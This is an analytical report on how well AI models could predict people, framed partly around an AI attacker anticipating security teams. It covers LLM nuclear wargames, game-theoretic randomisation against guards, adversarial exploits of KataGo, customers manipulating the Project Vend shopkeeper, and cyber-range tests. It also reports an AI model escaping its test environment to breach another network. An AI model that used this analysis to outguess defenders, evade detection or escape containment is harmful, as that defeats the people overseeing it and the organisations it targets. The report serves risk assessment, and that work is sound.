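The games also tested prediction, but only of other models. On a scale where a nuclear alert scores 125, tactical nuclear use 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are hard to judge without a baseline, such as the error from always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

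The forecasts could fail badly when a player changed course. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a wave of nuclear strikes on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats.

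No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether they would have acted differently. No country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, which suggests that the models are far too willing to use them. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, or that people may have been lucky so far and human restraint may be weaker than it looks. The game probably contributed too, since it had winners and losers, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only after researchers have calibrated them against known patterns of human reasoning.

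The best-known earlier study also lacks a comparison with people. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, and the worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human ratings. Base models predict people better than assistants do in many games, so GPT-4-Base may have been the most realistic player, but only a comparison with people could show whether it was.

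### How much do the rules matter?

Payne's results changed with the deadline even though the models stayed the same. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured the effect of such rules in a simpler setting, a small market where the best possible outcome is known. Four simulated buyers and four simulated sellers kept the same private values and costs while the trading rules changed. The three most valuable trades would produce a total gain of 120 per period ((100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65)).

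The traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gain when everyone submitted a sealed offer and a central system matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. They achieved 56.4% when buyers and sellers were paired at random and each pair had one chance to agree. The rules also changed which model looked most capable. Gemini achieved 100% with central matching but 35% when traders arrived one at a time, while Claude achieved 64% and 81%, respectively.

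Human traders also respond to market rules, so this sensitivity isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when a simulation's rules differ from those of the real situation. Someone simulating a crisis has to decide who can talk to whom, who moves first and how long they have. In a real crisis, officials may settle these things as they go or do something nobody anticipated. A market experiment can't show how large the resulting errors would be in a crisis, but it is a good reason to run any simulation under several sets of rules.

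### A simulated mayor and a simulated evacuation

Simulations outside war show more clearly how a model can behave plausibly without anyone knowing whether it is accurate. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, played the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week, it read the latest case numbers, recalled five earlier weeks, forecast the next week's cases and set a level of business restrictions. A complete shutdown cut transmission by 80%. In half the experiments, the simulated public also grew more careful as cases rose. At 1,000 cases a day, this caution cut transmission by a third even without restrictions.

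The simulated mayor tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan call this human-like, but a simple rule tying restrictions to case counts would do the same. They evaluated the mayor by the number of infections, the errors in its forecasts and the factors that drove its choices. None of these measures compares its decisions with those of real mayors. Records of real mayors' decisions exist for COVID-19, though the model's training data probably includes accounts of them.

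Giving the model a paragraph about how epidemics grow and how people react to them reduced infections over the year by about a third in the version where the public did not adapt. Averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model playing the mayor increased infections by about a third without the paragraph, but halved them with it. The extra knowledge made the model better at limiting infections, but it may also have made it less like a real mayor, who might delay restrictions because of an election or pressure from the restaurant owners' association.

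*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that a simulation can produce the right outcome without explaining how that outcome comes about in reality. This matters for prediction too, because a simple rule that adjusts restrictions the way a thermostat adjusts heat might match a mayor's decisions for months, then differ completely when a court rules the restrictions illegal.

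A simulation can be useful even if nobody relies on it for forecasts. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for about 16 months with a university's emergency planners, who did not use simulations when the project began. The final simulation had 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony moving around and passing on messages during various emergencies. The planners used it to train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan infrastructure.

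Li and colleagues recommend starting with situations that planners can check against reality. The university holds a graduation ceremony every year, so staff can compare the simulated crowd with a real one. They can't do the same for an attack by a gunman, and a crowd leaving calmly may be a poor guide to one running away.

### Why plausibility is a weak test

Many researchers never make such a comparison. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which several model agents interact to imitate human behavior. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable or their behavior resembled a known social pattern. Another seven used such checks as their only main evidence. Some studies asked a language model to judge how realistic the agents were, and most ran their simulation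 only once. One person classified the studies, so a second reader might get slightly different counts.

Larooij and Törnberg recommend judging a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether it is accurate enough for its purpose in the situations where people will use it. Several studies in their review simulated social media to test the effects of platform features, but validated the simulations by checking whether the posts read like real ones. Realistic posts are weak evidence that simulated users will react to a new feature as people would. Similarly, a simulated security chief may use the right jargon and still make different decisions from a real one.

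The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, sets out three requirements. Researchers should check the behavior that matters for the simulation's purpose, compare it with data from people, and report results from several runs. Lamparth and colleagues come closest to meeting all three for wargames, since they compared the models' actual choices with those of experts over many games, but their models are now more than two years old. Payne used newer models and recorded their choices in detail, but had no human data.

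*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed simulations and found none that was claimed to reproduce how much people vary, so these simulations could easily leave out an unusually reckless leader.

Real crises are also too rare to provide a good test. If a model correctly predicted the leader's choice in 14 of 20 comparable crises, its accuracy would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Its training data would also describe how most of these crises ended. Larooij and Törnberg describe one simulation, WarAgent, whose creators compared its alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. The model might match that record from memory, even with the countries' names removed. Le and colleagues could score their simulated institutions against public records because governments propose hundreds of AI laws, but no similarly large record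 exists for nuclear standoffs.

### Human wargames are hard to check too

One reply to these objections is that human wargames have the same weaknesses, yet governments rely on them. Lamparth and colleagues note that wargames have long informed decisions about weapons, military campaigns and foreign policy, despite small samples and limited grounds for generalizing. The players also know that nobody will die, so an expert who recommends a strike in a game might hesitate to recommend one in a real crisis.

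This reply is partly right. If experts in a wargame are an imperfect guide to leaders, a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about leaders. But a model's agreement with the experts is then also weaker evidence that it is right about leaders.

Human players also resemble real leaders and their advisers in ways that models don't. They get tired, worry about looking foolish and defer to senior colleagues, and some have worked in government or the military. This is a reason to expect them to act somewhat as leaders would, though it doesn't validate a wargame. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models, which made the play more "rational" and also increased the use of nuclear weapons in the games.

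A wargame with 214 experts takes a great deal of organizing, while a model can easily play the same game thousands of times. The extra games can uncover rare sequences of events that a few human teams would miss, but they can't correct a bias that is present in every game, just as simulating more survey respondents did not correct the errors in simulated polls.

Both kinds of wargame are therefore better for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. An AI planning an attack could use a simulation as the university's planners did, to find responses it had not thought of, such as a hospital disconnecting its network before anyone had confirmed an intrusion. It would still have to decide which responses to prepare for. Even if the hospital stayed connected in a thousand simulated games, that would be weak evidence that the real hospital would do the same.

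## What changes when the people being predicted adapt to the predictor?

Predictions about people often fail once those people respond to them. In simple contests, a defender who chooses at random can limit an attacker's gains even if the attacker knows the exact odds. But people are poor at choosing at random, so an attacker may do better than the theory suggests. AI systems that stay fixed have had mixed results against people who adapt. A strong amateur learned to beat the best public Go program in more than 90% of games. Video game teams, however, beat a system from OpenAI in only 42 of 7,257 games.

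### Holmes and Moriarty

In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows on another train and wants to get off at the same station as Holmes, while Holmes wants to avoid him.

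If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too. If Holmes foresees this, he will get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty foresees that, he will get off there too, and Holmes should stay on to Dover. Being cleverer doesn't help either of them, because any confident prediction by one gives the other a reason to do something different.

Morgenstern later worked with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose solution was for Holmes and Moriarty to choose at random. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) gives Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the boat, and 0 if Holmes gets away at Canterbury and the chase continues. With these scores, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60%, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 60%. They then meet 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Neither could improve his average score by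 changing his plan, even if he knew the other's probabilities.

### One guard and two sites

The same reasoning applies to security. Suppose two sites hold goods worth 3 and 1. One guard can protect only one site each night, and an attack succeeds only where the guard is absent. The table shows how much an attacker would earn on average if they knew how likely the guard was to be at each site.

| How the guard chooses | Attack on the site worth 3 | Attack on the site worth 1 |
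|---|---|---|
| Always the first site | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| First site three times in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the defender always guards the valuable site, the attacker goes to the other one and the defender loses 1 per night. Guarding the valuable site with probability 3/4 reduces the average loss to 0.75 whichever site the attacker picks, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker.

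The guard's choice for each night does have to stay secret. An attacker who could read the schedule would take 3 on a quarter of the nights and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. An attacker would earn the same by noticing that the guard went to the second site every fourth night. Stealing the schedule could therefore be worth far more than having a good model of the guard's psychology.

The attacker can protect itself in the same way. If it attacks the first site with probability 1/4 each night and the second site otherwise, it earns 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands. It doesn't have to predict the guard or learn anything. A model with frozen weights can therefore still be hard to predict, because it can choose its actions at random.

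The poker program Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2019, did not adjust to its opponents' habits, yet it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against professionals, who had 12 days to look for a weakness. But poker players all know the rules and the possible moves, while an attacker in the real world may not know how many sites there are, what each is worth to the defenders, or whether the guard can call for help.

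### When rational players cannot learn to predict each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved that in some games two players cannot learn the odds of each other's moves, however often they play and whatever method of learning they use.

Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. The prizes are treats such as an ice cream or a milkshake, so neither player knows exactly how much the other wants each one. They play once a day, and each sees what the other chose.

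Suppose A and B each choose heads or tails, and A wins if the choices match while B wins if they differ. B seems to be alternating, so A predicts that B will play tails next and will definitely play tails too. But if B is also good at predicting, B will expect tails and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict correctly only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the odds.

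A perfectly rational player has no reason to choose at random unless she values the two options equally. In Foster and Young's illustration, B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will play heads. B is then indifferent only if her liking for four different treats balances exactly. Her tastes could take any value within a range, so the probability of an exact balance is zero. She will therefore choose one side for certain, and so will A, so at least one of them is predicting badly.

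That argument assumes that the players care only about today's prize. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- The game has two players with opposed interests and a limited number of moves, and every equilibrium uses all of the moves.
- Each player's payoffs include a small random element that the other cannot see.
- The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's past moves.
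- The game repeats forever.

For almost all payoffs, at least one player then never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared gap between that player's forecast probabilities and the other's true probabilities never shrinks to zero. One version of the paper describes bad predictions in almost every round, but the abstract published in 2001 claims only that they occur "a positive fraction of the time", which is closer to what the theorem implies.

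The result offers defenders limited reassurance. It shows that the two sides cannot both learn to predict each other, but the side that fails could be the defenders. It also assumes that players see only past moves, whereas an attacker inside a company's network might read the defenders' plans. And it concerns the long run, while an attack may be over after a few moves.

Foster and Young also discuss an earlier, more optimistic theorem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to what the other will really do. A model trained on accounts of thousands of security incidents starts with very broad beliefs, which should help. But those beliefs would have to cover the defenders' whole plan, including how they would react to the model's own moves, and this condition is very hard to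 meet in games like matching pennies.

An outside observer has an easier task than a player. Foster and Young note that the players' average behavior may be quite regular even when neither player can predict the other's next move. A model that studies records of past incidents is an observer, but it becomes a player once it attacks.

### Forecasts that stop working when someone uses them

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of government planning, now called the Lucas critique. He argued that a pattern in past behavior may disappear when someone changes policy to take advantage of it. For example, economic records showed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government raised inflation on purpose to reduce unemployment, workers and companies would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment would return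 to its earlier level.

Suppose a company's records show that its accounts staff pay 98% of invoices under $500 without calling the supplier. That rate comes from a time when nearly all small invoices were genuine, so a fraudster who sends 100 fake invoices for $490 can't count on 98 payments. The first few fakes will probably succeed. After several suppliers deny having sent them, the staff will start calling about every invoice and stop paying the fakes.

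Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and knowledge, which change less than their habits do. A language model can do this to some extent, as it did with Manning and Horton's level-based instructions when the payoffs of the 11-20 game changed. If a model can identify why accountants skip the phone call that would catch a fake invoice, it can also predict what would make them start calling, though it is harder to predict whether that would take three fake invoices or thirty.

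Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name performative prediction, from a 2020 paper of that title by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and drivers who see a long delay take another route:

actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × forecast delay

Suppose a traffic app forecasts a 30-minute delay on a road, and enough drivers stay away to cut the delay to 15 minutes. If the app then forecasts 15 minutes, drivers return and the delay rises to 22.5. If the app keeps using the latest delay as its next forecast, its forecasts approach 20 minutes. That forecast is correct even after drivers see it and respond, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable.

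The process works because drivers react only mildly. If the formula were 50 − 1.5 × forecast, 20 minutes would still be the stable forecast. But if the app started at 22 and used each delay as its next forecast, the delays would be 17, then 24.5, then 13.25 minutes, moving further from 20 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved.

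In the guard example, no confident forecast of the guard's position is stable. If the attacker expected the guard to protect the first site and so planned to hit the second, a guard who learned this would go to the second. Only a forecast that gave the right odds for each site would be stable.

An attacker has one advantage over the app because it doesn't have to publish its forecasts. Defenders who haven't seen a forecast can respond only to what the attacker does. Old patterns in their behavior should therefore be most reliable for the attacker's first move and afterward until someone notices it.

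### People are bad at being unpredictable

The guard's mixed strategy works only if the guard can behave randomly, and people find this difficult. When they try to produce a random sequence, they usually switch between options too often, because long runs don't look random to them. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top tennis players at Wimbledon divided their serves between left and right in about the proportions theory requires, but switched sides more often than they would have by chance.

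A small habit of this kind can help the attacker a lot. Suppose the guard still spends a quarter of all nights at the second site, but never two nights in a row. After a night at the second site, the guard is always at the first, so the attacker can safely take the 1 from the second. After a night at the first site, the guard moves to the second with probability 1/3, so an attack on the first site gains 1 on average (3 × 1/3). The attacker now gets an average of 1 per night instead of 0.75, the same as if the guard had never left the first site.

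Practice and high stakes seem to help people act less predictably. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined more than 1,400 penalty kicks in professional soccer and found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones. But penalty takers know that the goalkeeper is trying to guess the direction, while a clerk deciding whether to check an invoice may not realize that anyone is predicting the decision.

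Researchers have also run security games with people as attackers. In a 2011 study, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues asked players to choose which of eight gates to attack, with three guards protecting them. The players knew how likely each gate was to be guarded. The defender did better when the researchers set those odds by assuming that people usually choose good options but often make mistakes, rather than that they always choose the best one. Knowing how people err thus helped the defender, and a model trained on human behavior might help an attacker in a similar way.

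People can also adapt in predictable ways. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people play a poaching game over several rounds. Players tended to return to the kinds of places where they had succeeded and avoid those where rangers had caught them. A predictor that accounted for this pattern did better than one that treated their preferences as fixed. Both studies tested people choosing targets, not security staff defending them. However, there is also laboratory evidence that opponents become harder to predict when they know about the predictor.

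Organizations also have habits of their own. A company may need approval from managers and lawyers before it changes an emergency procedure, so the old one can stay in force for days after someone notices it isn't working. But an organization can also make its decisions harder to predict by having a computer randomize them. Los Angeles airport began doing this in 2007, with a program that chose when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints. A model trained on everything written about airport police could learn how likely the program was to choose each road, but not which one it would choose the next day.

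### A Go program that people learned to beat

If a frozen model carried out an attack, the defenders could adapt while the model's weights stayed the same. The best-studied contest between an adapting player and a frozen one comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. This took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had.

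The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was running at a setting much stronger than the best human players. The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

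KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead through possible continuations. More lookahead reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 10 million steps of lookahead per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a much weaker amateur had also reported success.

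People could easily exploit KataGo's weakness, but they hadn't found it themselves. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports that the attacking program played more than a million games to discover it. Defenders would probably need a copy of an attacking AI to find a similar weakness in it. They might have one if the AI's weights were public or its developer was helping them. Otherwise they could study it only during the attack.

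### Repairs that stopped the last attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the updated program, even when KataGo looked only a little way ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different version of the trick.

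*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly by training new attackers against each one. The table shows how often the attackers won when the defended program used 65,536 steps of lookahead per move.

| Defense | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions (May 2024 version of KataGo) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and repairing the program | 42% |
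| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds of repair, an attacker was trained separately with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. It won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of lookahead, but only 4% when the program used 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new weaknesses took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to repair them.

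All of these repairs required changes to the program's weights, which a frozen system can't make. Tseng and colleagues suggest that systems might need defenses that update while an opponent is still searching for a weakness. They also note that people can easily tell a novice how to avoid the ring attack. KataGo can't read such advice, but a language model could receive it in its input. KataGo is therefore a poor guide to how a language model would cope with a weakness that someone had already described, though it is a better guide to how the model would cope with weaknesses it has no information about.

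In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, a top professional from South Korea, beat KataGo in a three-game match without a computer-discovered trick. He played with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third game by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights.

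PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first person to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. The conditions favored Shin. Besides the extra stones, he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Three games are too few to prove that Shin won because he changed tactics. But he could use the first game to plan the second, and KataGo started the second game exactly as it had started the first.

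### OpenAI Five's public matches

A fixed system did much better in the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. OpenAI Five learned the game by playing against itself. It lost two exhibition matches to professional teams in August 2018, but in April 2019 an improved version beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 system for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the system won 99.4% of them. Only 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total, so some teams won more than once and may have found tactics that worked reliably.

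This is good evidence that a fixed system can hold out against thousands of people trying to beat it. But the teams had only four days and no private copy to practice on. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years, until researchers could search for it automatically. The matches were also limited to 17 characters instead of the game's more than 100, which left fewer unusual tactics to try. OpenAI retired the system afterward, so nobody knows whether players would eventually have learned to beat it regularly.

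An earlier OpenAI program that played one-on-one Dota 2 was easier to exploit. After it beat a leading professional on stage in 2017, other players tried it and soon found odd tactics that worked, such as drawing the computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase.

OpenAI Five was a little more like a language model than KataGo is, because it kept a memory of earlier events in the match and had to act without seeing the whole map. But it had no memory of previous matches and no access to players' discussions of how to beat it. Players could tell one another what worked, as Go players did with the ring attack. Defenders who share reports of an attack would have the same advantage over a model without access to them.

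### A shopkeeper that customers could talk around

Project Vend is the closest of these cases to a general model that can read and reason. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, searched for suppliers, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers through Anthropic's messaging system.

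The staff soon learned that they could get better prices by asking. They talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let some people reduce their prices after the fact. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It had started stocking metal cubes after one employee asked for one as a joke, and it sold many at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

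An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this made little sense and announced a plan to end discounts, but within days it was offering them again. A model can therefore agree with a correct diagnosis of its mistake and still repeat it. Better notes, or a rule that the software enforced, might have prevented this.

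In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and a second model acting as chief executive. Weeks with losses became rare. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to set procedures, such as making the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting a price. The models and the tools changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

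Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop in their newsroom in late 2025, and the models did worse. The journalists persuaded the model running the shop to set its prices to zero. After the shop got a chief executive, they used forged company documents to convince the models that the board had suspended the executive's authority. The shop gave away a PlayStation 5, among other things, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

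In Project Vend, Claudius faced people who kept trying new approaches and told each other what worked, as people defending against an attack by an AI would. But Claudius was trained to be a helpful assistant, and Anthropic suspects that this made it too willing to grant requests. An AI trying to harm people would have less reason to please them. It might still be partly vulnerable, because the forged documents worked by giving the models false information, which could mislead an attacker whatever its goals.

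The models in Project Vend are also far behind current ones. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a recent contest in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of them, a repair blocked the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 separate tests, and an AI agent may be an easier opponent than a good security team. The attacker could also adapt by reading only because it had access to the repaired code. If the defenders had agreed by phone to watch one server more closely, the attacker would have had to infer the change from what they did next.

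## What is known about how security teams, regulators and operators respond to an attack by AI?

No published study seems to have scored a language model's predictions of how defenders would respond to an attack by an AI, so the evidence is indirect. AI agents have broken into many simulated company networks, but usually nobody was defending the networks. In crisis exercises, officials favored incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. In real incidents involving AI agents, the people responsible took between an hour and two months to respond.

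### What a model could have read about security teams

Security teams publish a lot about how they work, including standards, training courses, conference talks and reports on past intrusions. A model trained on this material can predict that a team will normally confirm an alert, work out how far the intruder has got, cut off the affected machines and restore them from backups.

Standards often leave open the choice that would matter most to an attacker. From 2012 to 2025, the US standards agency NIST advised teams in its incident-handling guide to weigh the likely damage against the need to preserve evidence and keep services running. A team following this advice could disconnect a server at once or leave it on to watch the intruder, so an attacker couldn't tell from the guide which response to expect.

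Companies keep secret the details that would show how they respond to an attack, such as which alerts their staff check and who is on duty at night. Public incident reports are also a biased sample, because they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed.

There is a long record of responses to automated attacks. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), points out that self-spreading programs have attacked computers since 1988 and argues that attacks at "machine speed" are not new. This record supports the view that a model could have learned how defenders react to fast attacks. However, an AI agent can change its approach, while those programs mostly followed fixed instructions.

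Hutchins improvised his best-known success. In 2017, he stopped WannaCry, a program that was locking computers around the world and demanding payment. He had found an unregistered web address in its code and registered it to track infections. He didn't know that the program would shut itself down if the address was active, so even a perfect model of his intentions would not have predicted the result.

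### Attacks on networks with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) describes a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

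The range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had also finished a second undefended range, called Cooling Tower. In July, AISI noted that its ranges still lacked active defenders.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

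Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and no response from people or AI. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The table compares these results with those of a study that added defenders.

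| Test | Attacker | Defenders | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | None | 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | None | 6 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | None | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Automatic protection only | 12 of 12 runs |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Automatic protection only | 11 of 11 completed runs |
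| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Several models | None | 41% to 100% |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Several models | AI agents | 0% to 55% |

AISI's results are strong evidence that models can break into systems, but they provide no evidence about whether models can predict what defenders will do, because the tests had no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team a long time to notice it. With no one watching, the model also had little reason to avoid detection, so the test can't show how well it would have hidden from a real team.

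### What live defenders change

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), shown in the last two rows of the table, tested AI agents as defenders that watched the network and responded during the attack. In a military intelligence scenario, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes without losing any of the 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the attacker still got in, but it took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines.

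The most important factor in these contests was how much of the network the defenders could monitor. This puts an attacker relying on public text at a disadvantage, since companies rarely publish what they monitor. Defenders can also use AI to change a network before an attack. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, then fixed several real ones.

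The defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were AI agents, so the study provides no direct evidence about human teams. It does report that the agents made the same kinds of security mistakes as human defenders, which is some reason to think that a model could simulate a security team. But a simulated team could make the same kinds of mistakes as a real team and still act much sooner or later.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading AI systems set off decoys and left warning signs when they faced defenses. The systems may have failed to anticipate the defenders, or anticipated them but lacked the skill to stay hidden. The paper dates from June, so the newest models may do better.

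Tests with live defenders are still rare, partly because they are expensive. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments now need active defenders, but warn that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

Organizers could use such exercises to test prediction directly, for example by pausing an eight-hour exercise every ten minutes and asking a model whether the defenders will disconnect a machine before the next pause. If the defenders do so in six of the 48 intervals, a model that always answered "no" would be right 87.5% of the time. A model would have to identify some of the six intervals in advance to show any skill.

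### Decoys work even on attackers who expect them

Some defenders set up decoys, which are fake machines or files that real users have no reason to touch, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. The best evidence on how decoys affect attackers comes from *The Tularosa Study*, an experiment with more than 130 professionals who test clients' networks by trying to break into them.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared how much progress four groups of attackers made. The groups differed in whether the network contained decoys and whether the researchers told participants that it might. The control group had no decoys and no warning. The combination of decoys and a warning changed the attackers' behavior most.

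Warning participants about the decoys did not cancel the decoys' effect in this study. A language model that has read about decoys is in a similar position to the warned participants. It can't work out from general knowledge which machines are fake, and defenders can place the decoys at random. If one machine in ten is a decoy, an attacker that picks ten machines at random has a 65% chance of touching at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

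The study's participants were people, who may respond to a warning with anxiety or excessive caution that a model would not show. The study also measured how attackers respond to defenders, not the reverse. It is good evidence that knowing a defense exists may not be enough to get past it, but it doesn't show how accurately attackers can predict a security team's next decision.

### Who noticed real intrusions by AI?

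In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic, which was running the model, noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts and warning the targets. If an AI ran on hardware its developer couldn't monitor, the developer couldn't detect an attack this way, and detection would depend more on the targets' own security teams.

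Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists two later cases. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's network. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious.

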